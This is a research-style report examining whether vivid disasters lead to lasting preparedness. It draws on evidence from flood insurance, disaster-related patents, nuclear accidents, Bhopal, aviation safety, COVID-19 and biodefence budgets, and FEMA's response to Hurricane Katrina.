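Flood insurance shows the timing more clearly, because homeowners must decide every year whether to renew it. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher 2013; final version 2014) tracked insurance in American communities before and after large floods from 1990 to 2007. The federal government sets premiums for the whole country and doesn't raise them for a house that has flooded, so a jump in sales after a flood reflects a change in what homeowners believe or notice rather than a change in price.

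In the year of a flood, the number of flood insurance policies per person rose by 8 per cent. It peaked the next year at 9 per cent above the level before the flood, then fell steadily. After nine years, Gallagher could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. After a second flood, the number rose and fell in the same way.

Homeowners could already have known most of what these floods taught them. Most communities have decades of flood records, and official maps show the risk to each property. Gallagher (2014) noted in a plain-language summary that homeowners discounted floods from many years ago, even though the maps took those floods into account.

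Salience seems to explain the response better than information does. Sales also rose in communities that had not flooded but shared a television market with one that had, and the increase was about a third as large as in the flooded communities. It was the same size whether or not the two communities had similar flood histories, although a flood in a similar place should be more informative. Sales were no higher after costly floods than after less costly ones.

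Gallagher could not tell whether residents forgot the flood or were replaced by newcomers who had not experienced it. Flood insurance coverage fell faster in growing communities, where more residents would have arrived after the flood. But the decline did not differ significantly between counties with many new arrivals and those with few. The cause matters to a town that wants to stay prepared, because a yearly reminder might help people who forget, while newcomers first need to learn that the flood happened.

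The rise was also small compared with the number of people without insurance. *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption Among US Households* (Diffenbaugh and Burke, 2024) cites estimates that more than two-thirds of American properties exposed to flooding are uninsured. If a third of a town's exposed homes were insured, a 9 per cent increase would raise the share to about 36 per cent. Price alone does not explain the gap. *Adaptation and Adverse Selection in Markets for Natural Disaster Insurance* reports that fewer than 60 per cent of homeowners in high-risk zones buy insurance, although their premiums cover only two-thirds of what it costs to insure them. Gallagher described most premiums as 30 to 40 per cent above expected damage, so whether a typical homeowner is wrong to go without insurance depends partly on the home's location.

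Public concern can fade much faster than insurance coverage. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding, according to polls that Healy and Malhotra cite. By the middle of 2008, only 2 per cent of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The difference between the questions exaggerates the fall, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. After an earlier hurricane, Betsy, in 1965, the federal government set out to improve the city's levees by 1978, then postponed completion to 1991 and later to 2008. The work was still incomplete when Katrina hit in 2005.

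A government can sometimes act before attention fades. Experts had warned for years that weak levees exposed California's Central Valley to catastrophic floods. In 2006 the state's voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control, after a campaign that pointed to Katrina. The measure won 67 per cent in Los Angeles County, where little of the money would go. This fits Kingdon's account, because a disaster two thousand miles away drew attention to a problem that specialists had already studied. The bonds also committed the money at once, so funding for the levees did not depend on voters remembering Katrina at every later budget. Gallagher similarly suggests insurance contracts that last several years or renew automatically.

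### Patents after disasters

Inventors respond to disasters more clearly than governments do. Miao and Popp counted patents for earthquake-proof buildings, earthquake detection, flood control and drought-resistant crops in their 2013 working paper *Necessity as the Mother of Invention* (published as an article in 2014). Their data covered up to 30 countries over about 25 years. They compared each country with itself over time and controlled for its income, its total patents and worldwide trends in technology.

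All four technologies attracted more patents after relevant disasters. An additional 1,000 earthquake deaths raised the expected number of patents for earthquake-proof buildings over the following five years by about 19 to 24 per cent. An additional 1,000 flood deaths raised patents for flood control by 88 per cent, and an extra $1 billion of drought damage raised patents for drought-resistant crops by about 20 per cent. *Disaster-mitigating and general innovative responses to climate disasters* (Hu, Lei and colleagues, 2018) found a similar response in Chinese provinces between 2005 and 2013.

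Miao and Popp argue that a disaster makes people more aware of a risk, so companies expect to sell more protection against it and invest in research. A company can keep the profit from its invention and a homeowner benefits directly from buying insurance, but a politician who pays for a levee may win no votes. This difference may explain why insurance purchases and patents rose after disasters while public preparedness budgets and policy grades hardly changed.

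The effect on patents generally became insignificant after about five years. But others can still use the patented designs after people have stopped worrying, and Miao and Popp found that a larger stock of old flood-control patents led to more new ones. A short burst of attention can therefore have lasting results if it produces knowledge, which doesn't have to be renewed like a budget.

Patents don't necessarily protect people. A patent may describe a building that nobody constructs, and Miao and Popp did not measure whether the inventions saved lives. They concluded that private companies are unlikely to invent much for a warmer climate until the damage has occurred, and suggested that public research money might help fill the gap. This comes close to the necessity claim for private inventors, but they found only that disasters raise the number of patents, not that inventors would produce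 none without a disaster.

### Sufficiency, and the missing adversary

On these figures, a salient disaster is not enough to make governments invest in preparedness. American counties with heavy damage did not get significantly more preparedness money, and countries with unusually bad years did not report better policies. Disasters did change what homeowners bought and what inventors worked on, so they can cause some preparation. How much seems to depend on who pays, who benefits and whether the commitment outlasts the public's attention.

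The same figures cover only floods, droughts and earthquakes, which involve no enemy, so researchers cannot tell from them whether governments would have done more against one.

Healy and Malhotra's budget figures allow a rough comparison between preparedness for natural disasters and for terrorism. Federal spending on natural-disaster preparedness, excluding firefighting, fell from $1.59 a person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 before the 2004 election. Over the same period, preparedness spending for firefighting rose from about $0.16 to $3.02 a person, mostly through grants linked to terrorism. Healy and Malhotra attribute the fall to a shift in priorities after September 11.

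This fits the prediction claim, but the attacks were vivid as well as hostile, and they killed far more Americans than any natural disaster of those years. Healy and Malhotra also offer an explanation for airport security spending that does not depend on an enemy. Passengers see the guards and scanners every time they fly, while most people never see flood prevention work.

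## Safety programmes that began after accidents and epidemics

Reactor meltdowns, gas leaks and pandemics are too rare for researchers to have the kind of statistics they have on floods, so the evidence comes from case histories. These can't show how often accidents lead to reform, but they do show how fast the reforms came, what they built on and whether they lasted.

### Three Mile Island and the industry's own inspectors

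In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. They found the open valve after about twenty minutes, and the reactor, which was running at low power, suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor warned colleagues that the same mistake at another plant could uncover the core. The company still had not passed his warning on to other plants in March 1979, when a valve of the same kind stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators again cut the cooling water, this time to a trickle, and part of the core melted.

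The accident at Three Mile Island released little radiation, which had no detectable effect on anyone's health, according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. But about 140,000 people left the area. President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician, which reported in October 1979. It concluded that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if people had not made mistakes, according to a history published by the NRC. Kemeny's commission blamed both the industry and the regulator for neglecting operator training.

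After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC tightened its rules on training, control-room design and emergency planning. It also required plants to report serious events immediately and opened an operations centre staffed around the clock, according to NucNet's *Three Mile Island Led to Sweeping and Permanent Changes*. Reactor owners set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), within nine months of the accident, according to NEI's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* reports that they incorporated it before the Kemeny commission published its final report.

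The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams of engineers and operators, some borrowed from other companies, to inspect each plant about every two years. It grades the plant and shows the grades to the chief executives of the other companies, and the industry's mutual insurer considers them when setting premiums. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators slept on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the owner's board that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry, and the company's chief executive soon left.

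Reactor owners had financial reasons to accept this long after the public had stopped thinking about Three Mile Island. American law makes every owner contribute if an accident at any plant causes more damage than that plant's insurance covers. Another meltdown could also lead the government to close reactors whose owners had done nothing wrong. INPO therefore depends much less on public attention than a levee budget does. It still attracts members, including a developer of new reactor designs, as Nuclear Newswire's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* reports.

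American reactors produced about 56 per cent of their maximum output in 1980 and have produced around 90 per cent in most years since 2000. They also have far fewer unplanned shutdowns. INPO's work is only part of the explanation, because the NRC's rules changed over the same period and better-run companies bought many of the plants. INPO's inspections have also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant with the near miss in 1977, discovered that acid had eaten a hole almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the cooling water.

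### Chernobyl, Fukushima and international agreements

The Three Mile Island accident led to no treaty. In 1982, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, began sending teams to review the safety of nuclear plants, but only when a government invited them. In 1984 and 1985, it also published non-binding guidelines on how countries should warn each other of a radioactive release and help each other afterwards.

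On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government told no one abroad. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected the fallout, and the Soviet government acknowledged the accident only after Sweden demanded an explanation. That summer, government experts met at the IAEA in Vienna and agreed on two conventions in four weeks, using existing guidelines as a basis. Governments adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion. One requires a country to notify others of an accident that could send radiation across a border, and the other sets out how countries ask for and give help.

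The two conventions adopted soon after Chernobyl cover warning and relief, and neither sets rules for building or running reactors. Preventive measures took longer. In 1989 the companies that operate reactors founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which copied INPO's system of inspections by colleagues from other plants. Governments did not adopt a convention on reactor safety until 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing each other's reports, without inspections or penalties.

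In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and cut off its power, and three reactors melted down. By September the IAEA's members had endorsed an action plan that encouraged but did not require countries to check their reactors and invite reviewers. Switzerland then proposed to strengthen the 1994 convention, but in 2015 governments adopted a non-binding declaration instead. The accident led to larger changes within individual countries. Japan replaced its regulator and temporarily shut all its reactors, and only 14 had restarted by the end of 2024. American companies bought portable pumps and generators for their plants and put spare sets in two national depots.

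| Accident | Rating on the IAEA's scale (maximum 7) | Harm abroad | Main international result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 5 | None detected | Voluntary safety reviews from 1982 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | 7 | Fallout across much of Europe | Two binding conventions in five months, WANO in 1989 |
| Fukushima, 2011 | 7 | Slight, since most of the fallout over the sea fell in the Pacific | Voluntary action plan in six months |

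Chernobyl and Fukushima are both rated 7, the highest level on the scale, but Fukushima released far less radiation. Chernobyl also met five conditions that seem to make an agreement more likely after a disaster. An institution with the right expertise already existed. The cause was clear, since the radiation came from one known reactor. The harm crossed borders. Governments on both sides of the Cold War wanted an agreement, including the Soviet leadership, which had recently adopted a policy of greater openness. Finally, the IAEA's guidelines offered a workable solution.

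Governments could act so fast after Chernobyl in 1986 partly because the IAEA already had staff in place. Many of the experts knew each other, the Soviet Union was a member, and nobody had to agree on where to meet or who would write the first draft. A new organisation might have needed years. But the IAEA also existed in 1979 and 2011, so it can't explain why only Chernobyl led to new treaties. Harm across borders better explains why Chernobyl led to treaties and Three Mile Island did not. After Fukushima in 2011, there was also less left to agree on, because a duty to warn already existed. Further binding rules would have given foreigners a say in how each country ran its reactors, and several countries with large nuclear industries opposed that. Three accidents are too few to show how much each of the five conditions matters.

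Specialists had a warning before all three accidents. Before Chernobyl, a 1983 test at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had shown that inserting the control rods to shut down a reactor of the same type could briefly raise its power. In 2008 Fukushima's owner calculated that a tsunami of over 15 metres could reach the plant, which had defences designed for less than 6 metres, but put off building a higher wall. None of these warnings held the attention of the public or senior officials, so they fit the claim that societies need a salient threat. But when companies acted on a warning in time, there was no accident for historians to study.

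### Bhopal and American chemical plants

On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The reaction released about 40 tonnes of poisonous gas over the surrounding neighbourhoods and killed thousands of people. The plant's managers had turned off the tank's refrigeration, and a tower meant to burn off escaping gas was out of service.

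Union Carbide's plant at Institute, West Virginia, made the same chemical that had leaked at Bhopal. In August 1985 a leak of other chemicals from the plant sent about 135 people to hospital, which made it harder for Americans to treat Bhopal as a foreign problem. No federal law then gave neighbours a general right to know what a plant stored, but some states and cities had passed such laws after campaigns by unions and environmental groups. Congress therefore had models to copy.

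Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in October 1986, less than two years after the Bhopal gas leak. The act requires plants to tell local emergency planners which dangerous chemicals they hold. Many plants also have to report how much they release each year, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures. Over the first decade or so, companies reported that their releases of the original set of chemicals had fallen by nearly half. But most of these releases are routine emissions, and a plant could cut them every year without reducing its risk of an accident.

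Bhopal led to disclosure fairly quickly, but rules to prevent such a failure took much longer and required further deaths, this time in the United States. Congress ordered the rules in 1990, the year after an explosion at a plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 workers. The federal workplace safety agency issued its rule in 1992, more than seven years after Bhopal. It requires plants that hold large quantities of listed chemicals to work out what could go wrong at each stage of a process, repeat the analysis at least every five years, inspect critical equipment and investigate near misses. In 1996 the EPA added a rule that requires companies to estimate how far a worst-case release would travel.

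The main rules have lasted, but later additions have been less stable. In 2013 ammonium nitrate, which neither rule covered, exploded at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, and killed 15 people. The EPA strengthened its rule in January 2017 but did not add ammonium nitrate to the list. It withdrew most of the changes in 2019 under the next president, restored many of them in 2024 under another, and announced in 2025 that it would reconsider them again.

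Fear of an adversary also undid some of the openness that Bhopal had brought. After the September 11 attacks, the EPA took companies' risk plans off its website in case terrorists used them to choose targets. Guards and secrecy may help against an attacker, but people living near a plant need to know what is in its tanks, whether the danger is a bomb or corrosion.

### How aviation came to learn without crashes

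For decades, flying became safer mainly through crash investigations, so each lesson came after people had died. After two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people, Congress created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

On 1 December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United, which had recently started an internal reporting programme, warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's crew.

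The FAA set up a national reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports through what became the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's staff remove the names from the reports. The FAA waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. Pilots, controllers and others have since sent in about two million reports.

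Two crashes in 1996 led to another safety programme. A ValuJet plane went down in Florida, killing 110 people, and TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island, killing 230. President Clinton appointed a commission on aviation safety and security within days of the TWA explosion, when many people suspected a bomb. Investigators eventually concluded that fuel vapour had exploded in a tank, so the adversary people had in mind when the commission began did not exist. The commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 per cent in ten years. In 1997 the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions responded by forming the Commercial Aviation Safety Team.

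The team began by studying records of past crashes. It estimated how much each possible remedy would reduce the risk and asked its members to adopt the best ones, such as a device that warns pilots when they are flying towards high ground. As crashes became rarer, the team turned to incident reports and data recorded on ordinary flights. According to the FAA, the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008.

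Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, calculated that about one passenger worldwide died for every 350,000 who boarded a plane between 1968 and 1977. Between 2018 and 2022 the rate was one in 13.7 million, about 39 times lower. The risk had been falling before NASA received its first report, and better engines, simulators and navigation also contributed, so it is hard to say how much the reporting systems added.

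Aviation is the best evidence that a safety programme can continue long after the disaster that started it. After a crash near Buffalo in February 2009, US airlines went almost 16 years without another major crash, and accidents on their scheduled flights killed only two passengers in that time. The safety team kept meeting and pilots kept filing reports. They had no enemy or recent catastrophe to motivate them, although everyone in the industry knew how serious the consequences of a crash would be.

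But collecting reports doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Federal investigators found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these cases they were much closer. The FAA had the data but restricted the helicopter route only after the collision.

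Aviation analysts also have more harmless mistakes to study than people who work on most catastrophic risks. US airlines make roughly ten million flights a year, so a mistake that occurs once in 10,000 flights happens about a thousand times a year, nearly always without harm. A laboratory that works with dangerous viruses may have a handful of incidents in a decade. Chemical plants and reactors fall somewhere between, and their owners can learn from each other's near misses only if somebody shares the information.

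### Preparedness after COVID-19

COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans and disrupted almost everyone's life for at least a year, so the threat was surely salient. The United States also had institutions ready to use new money. A 2006 law had created a federal office for health emergencies, now called the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), and within it BARDA, an agency that pays companies to develop vaccines and drugs. Both drew on the biodefence programmes that followed the attacks of 2001. Congress renewed the law in 2013 and 2019 and changed it each time in response to recent emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act*.

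Congress spent about $4.6 trillion on pandemic relief and response. It also raised the ordinary preparedness budget, though by far less. BARDA's annual funding rose from $562 million in 2020 to more than $1 billion in 2026, and funding for the Strategic National Stockpile of medical supplies rose from $705 million to $1 billion. Both increases exceeded inflation.

Larger proposals failed. The White House's $65 billion plan of 2021 never received most of its money. President Biden later asked for $20 billion in guaranteed biodefence funding across the health agencies (ASPR, *FY 2025 President’s Request*), but Congress did not provide it. A spending package in March 2024 gave the stockpile an extra $15 million but took back $4.3 billion of COVID-19 money (Axios, 2024). Several parts of the preparedness law were due to expire in September 2023, and Congress extended them only temporarily. A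 bipartisan attempt to renew the law at the end of 2024 failed with the larger health package that contained it, according to *Twenty years of PAHPA* by GHTC, a coalition that lobbies for health research.

ASPR's total budget has barely changed since the emergency ended. It was $3.63 billion each year from 2023 to 2025 and about $3.69 billion in 2026. For 2027, President Trump asked Congress to cut it to $3.34 billion. The table gives the main budget lines in millions of dollars, from ASPR's *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request*.

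| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA | 1,015 | 1,050 | 654 |
| Project BioShield | 825 | 850 | 725 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 980 | 1,000 | 938 |
| Pandemic influenza | 308 | 308 | 308 |
| Grants for hospital preparedness | 240 | 240 | 0 |

About $105 million of BARDA's reduction would only move salaries to another part of the budget. The request would also end the Medical Reserve Corps, which has more than 260,000 volunteers, and spend more on making medicines in the United States to reduce reliance on foreign suppliers.

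Congress rejected the president's previous plan to reorganise the health department and cut its funding, according to Faust (2026), in *The President's 2027 Budget wants the destroy the CDC again*. For 2027, the House Appropriations Committee approved a cut of only $44 million to ASPR. Its bill would take $237 million from hospital preparedness but give more to Project BioShield and the stockpile, according to Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *House bill puts $48.8 billion toward biomedical research while cutting CDC*. BioShield buys drugs and vaccines against threats that the Department of Homeland Security has identified, such as anthrax. The committee's choice fits the claim that protection against an adversary attracts money more easily, though one bill is weak evidence.

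The final figures were still undecided in late 2026. Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills when the fiscal year began on 1 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). The Senate committee did not release its health bill until November, as KFF's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations* (2026) shows.

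ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) estimates that the government needs $66.9 billion for vaccines, drugs, tests and stockpiles for the five years from 2025 to 2029. If funding stays at the level proposed for 2026, the agencies will get about half of that, leaving a shortfall of $33.5 billion. An earlier edition found a shortfall of $46.4 billion for 2023 to 2027. The agencies that would receive the money wrote these estimates without considering the government's other expenses. Prashant Yadav, a specialist in medical supply chains, also criticised the latest one for lacking a coherent plan, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*.

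The $33.5 billion shortfall against what the agency wanted does not by itself prove under-preparation, but it comes to only $6.7 billion a year. One pandemic like COVID-19 a century would cost the country an average of $160 billion a year, so filling the gap would pay for itself if it reduced that loss by a little over 4 per cent (6.7 ÷ 160). That seems a small reduction to expect from having vaccines and drugs ready sooner, though nobody has measured the effect.

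Some of the new institutions didn't last either. Congress created a White House office for pandemic preparedness at the end of 2022, and it opened in 2023. Officials paused its work in June 2025, according to HealthDay's *NIH Institute Told To Drop ‘Biodefense’ and 'Pandemic Preparedness' Language From Website* (2026). Like the security council's directorate after Ebola, it lasted only a few years. In August 2025 the health department also began winding down 22 BARDA projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the technology behind the most widely used American COVID-19 vaccines. The knowledge of how to make these vaccines remains, but companies now have less public money to develop it.

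The European Union also set up a health emergency authority in 2021, with a planned budget of €6 billion over six years. In 2022, donors created a Pandemic Fund at the World Bank for poorer countries. The Bank and the World Health Organization (WHO) had estimated that the world needed another $10.5 billion a year for preparedness. The fund raised about $2 billion in its first rounds of donations, less than a quarter of the estimated need for one year.

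A salient threat is therefore not sufficient if "prepare" means investing anything close to what the expected harm would justify. COVID-19 led to some extra spending and some new institutions, so a salient threat is sufficient only if that counts as preparing. If a pandemic on that scale did not produce a lasting commitment, a smaller warning is unlikely to produce one just because it is vivid.

### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

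According to the WHO, governments decided in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic agreement, and the World Health Assembly adopted it as a legally binding instrument on 20 May 2025. But they left the hardest part, the sharing of pathogens and benefits, for a later annex. Countries would quickly hand over samples and genetic data of dangerous new pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would offer the WHO a target of 20 per cent of the vaccines, tests and drugs they made during a pandemic, with at least half of that share donated.

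Negotiators did not finish the annex in time for the Assembly's meeting in May 2026, and the new target is May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Deutschlandfunk's *Ebola-Epidemie im Kongo* (2026) reported in November 2026, during another Ebola epidemic, that no country can ratify the agreement until the annex is finished. The United States has left the WHO and takes no part. The agreement gives the WHO no power to enforce it.

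COVID-19 met two of the conditions that helped after Chernobyl, since the harm crossed borders and the WHO had experts and a place to negotiate. But governments disputed where the virus came from, and the United States and China blamed each other. Governments also disagreed about what an agreement should do. Poorer countries, which had waited for vaccines while richer ones bought up the early supply, wanted guaranteed access before they promised to share pathogen samples.

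The negotiators are also asking more of governments than the 1986 conventions did, which mainly required them to notify other countries of a nuclear accident. Countries had already accepted a similar duty for disease in 2005, when they revised the International Health Regulations after the 2003 SARS epidemic and agreed to report serious outbreaks to the WHO within 24 hours of assessing them. After COVID-19, they still had to settle who would give up vaccines in an emergency, when their own voters would want those doses first. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 negotiators were still discussing which pathogens the annex should cover and which laboratories and databases should handle them. Some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes.

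## Preparedness programmes directed at an enemy

The reactor accidents, the Bhopal gas leak and COVID-19 all frightened people, although no enemy caused them. If enemies move people to prepare, programmes against terrorists, hackers and the Soviet Union should have raised money more easily and kept it longer, and several did. But a government can spend such money on the wrong things, and with nuclear weapons the money paid for the hazard itself. For each programme, it therefore matters both whether having an enemy helped raise money and whether the money reduced the risk.

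### Biodefence after the anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The United States had already begun to prepare for such attacks. It had started a national stockpile of medical supplies in 1998, and Brookings' *The other 4+1* describes funding to counter biological dangers as fairly strong by then. After September 11 and the letters, Congress provided far more money. By one official count, federal funding to counter bioterrorism grew about twentyfold between 1999 and 2004.

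In *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, Sell and Watson (2013) added up what nine federal agencies spent on protecting civilians from biological attack. The table gives their figures in billions of dollars, with estimates for 2013.

| Fiscal year | Total | Of which Project BioShield | Programmes with no purpose except biodefence (including BioShield) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2005 (five years) | 24.4 | 3.4 | 6.4 |
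| 2006 | 5.8 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 2008 | 5.5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2009 | 8.2 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 2011 | 5.7 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2013 | 5.9 | 0 | 0.5 |

Excluding BioShield, spending stayed between about $5.5 billion and $6 billion a year from 2006 to 2013. Inflation reduced its purchasing power by roughly an eighth, but the funding still lasted a long time given that there had been no new attack. By comparison, the rise in flood insurance that Gallagher measured had disappeared after nine years.

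Drug companies had little reason to develop an anthrax vaccine that no hospital would order, so in 2004 the US government promised, through Project BioShield, to buy such products if companies could make them. Congress set aside $5.6 billion at the start and released it in three instalments over the following years. The last instalment accounts for most of the jump in 2009, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Like California's levee bonds, the arrangement committed the money while people were still frightened, but it did not guarantee results. The first large contract, worth $877 million, went to a small company called VaxGen for a new anthrax vaccine, and the government cancelled it in 2006 before receiving any doses.

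Much of the spending also helped against natural disease. Of the $78.8 billion that Sell and Watson counted from 2001 to the budget proposed for 2014, only $13.9 billion, or 18 per cent, went to programmes with no purpose other than biodefence. The rest included grants to help hospitals cope with a rush of patients and basic research on how microbes cause disease. Fear of an attacker may therefore have led Congress to fund protection against dangers that involve no attacker. How much it funded for that reason is less certain, because Sell and Watson counted a programme's whole budget if one major element served biodefence, and Congress might have funded some of the research anyway.

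A product meant only for defence against an attack can also be useful in a natural outbreak. The United States paid for a new smallpox vaccine because it feared that terrorists might release the virus. In 2022 doctors used the vaccine against mpox, a related disease that was spreading naturally. However, the government had let millions of doses in the national stockpile expire without replacing them, and clinics ran short.

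The choice of enemy also affected what officials bought. After the 2009 influenza pandemic used up most of the stockpile's face masks, officials replaced few of them, and for much of the next decade they spent close to half of the stockpile's yearly budget on anthrax vaccine. Funding also fell for the grants most useful in any epidemic. Sell and Watson calculated that the budget proposed for 2014 would leave hospital preparedness grants 46 per cent below their 2006 level.

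Efforts to stop anyone from making or using biological weapons received a small share of federal biodefense funding. The Federation of American Scientists' *Breakdown of Federal Funding for Biodefense 2001-2007* puts it at 2 per cent of more than $36 billion. The federation's *Understanding President Bush's FY2009 Biodefense Budget Request* puts it at about 7 per cent before the September 2001 attacks, about 3 per cent just after them, and about 7 per cent again by 2008. A smaller share can still mean more money, since spending on prevention more than quadruples if the budget grows tenfold while prevention's share falls from 7 to 3 per cent. But the new money went overwhelmingly to coping with an attack after it happened.

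Nobody has carried out a comparable biological attack in the United States since 2001, but there is no way to tell how much the spending contributed to that. Some of the spending achieved little. BioWatch, a network of air samplers in large cities, cost about $750 million from 2007 through the proposed 2014 budget. In its first decade it raised more than a hundred alarms, all caused by naturally occurring microbes.

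The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters had come from Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove the case. If the FBI was right, more biodefence research can increase the danger it is meant to reduce, because it gives more people access to the pathogens.

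### FEMA and Hurricane Katrina

In March 2003 FEMA, until then an independent agency, became part of the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS), along with 21 other agencies or parts of agencies. President Bush directed the department to prepare for all hazards, whether terrorist attacks, accidents or natural disasters, but its spending and planning focused heavily on terrorism.

*Homeland Security* (2005), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, came out in July, seven weeks before Hurricane Katrina. It found that the Department of Homeland Security had awarded $11.3 billion to state and local governments in four years, mainly to prepare for terrorism. The department based its planning on 15 imagined emergencies, of which 12 were terrorist attacks. The other three were an influenza pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane. Only two of the more than 200 homeland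 security exercises listed for 2004 dealt with hurricanes, according to PBS (2006).

Police, fire and emergency officials told GAO that the grants concentrated too much on terrorism. They looked for equipment and training that would also help in the emergencies they faced more often. GAO interviewed 69 emergency departments and state officials in ten states, but it did not choose the departments at random, so their answers may not be typical. Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005) reports that GAO also concluded that summer that DHS had not yet applied risk-based management, which directs money by the likelihood and size of each danger.

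The department's defenders could reply that most preparation for terrorism also helps with other disasters. DHS had listed 36 capabilities that emergency services needed, and GAO judged that 30 of them applied to both. Search and rescue, for example, is the same work whether a building collapses in an explosion or an earthquake. The real exceptions were in prevention, since police can stop an attack but not a hurricane. DHS also said that it had not ranked the 15 emergencies by likelihood and had used them only to work out what capabilities the country needed.

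This is a good argument for sharing equipment, but a count of capabilities is a poor measure of how much of each a city has, or of whether anyone has practised using it. A fire service can own excellent radios but have no buses to evacuate people who don't have cars. The list dated only from spring 2005, and GAO noted that without common performance standards it was hard to tell what the grants had achieved.

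Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005 and killed well over a thousand people. The following April, the department's Inspector General concluded that the department's focus on terrorism had left it unable to deal with the aftermath, according to WUNC's *Report Slams Homeland Response to Katrina* (2006). He found poor communications, weak coordination between agencies, and supplies that did not reach the places that needed them. Former FEMA director Michael Brown told Senate investigators that he had repeatedly warned the White House that the agency lacked money and staff, as recorded in the Senate committee's report, *Hurricane Katrina*. Brown had resigned in disgrace and had a reason to blame others, but his complaint is consistent with the grant figures.

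Other explanations for the poor response to Hurricane Katrina compete with the focus on terrorism. According to American City & County's *Senate Homeland Security Committee*, the Senate committee's first explanation was that federal, state and local officials had failed to prepare for a catastrophe they had been warned about. In 2004 officials had rehearsed for a fictional Hurricane Pam that flooded New Orleans, but they had not applied all the lessons by the time Katrina arrived. Heritage Foundation's *The Senate's Katrina Report Draft* blames the federal government for spreading money among states and cities instead of building up the forces that only it can supply. Cuts to disaster prevention also began before September 11. In February 2001 the Bush administration proposed ending Project Impact, FEMA's programme to help towns reduce damage before disasters.

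The Coast Guard's response to Katrina is evidence against blaming the new department itself. The Coast Guard joined DHS on the same day as FEMA and also took on counterterrorism work, yet it rescued more than 30,000 people after the storm. It kept its own boats, helicopters and crews, who carried out rescues every week. FEMA depended much more on coordinating other agencies, and it had lost control of many of the preparedness grants that had given it close ties with local officials. The focus on terrorism therefore seems to have done most harm where it changed what people practised and whom they worked with.

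In 2006 Congress returned most preparedness work to FEMA and required it to assess the country's ability to respond to disasters. The grants aimed mainly at terrorism continued, and GAO later counted $20.3 billion allocated through the four largest programmes. Concern about an adversary had prompted the funding, and a natural disaster then led the government to partly correct how it used the money.

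### Safety devices in nuclear weapons

Fear of the Soviet Union led the United States to build a nuclear stockpile that peaked at more than 31,000 warheads in 1967. They were meant to deter an attack, but any of them could explode by accident. Military planners wanted weapons that would always work when the president ordered their use and never explode otherwise. These aims conflict because every lock or safety switch adds a part that might fail in wartime. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, expected only minutes of warning before a Soviet strike and usually put readiness first.

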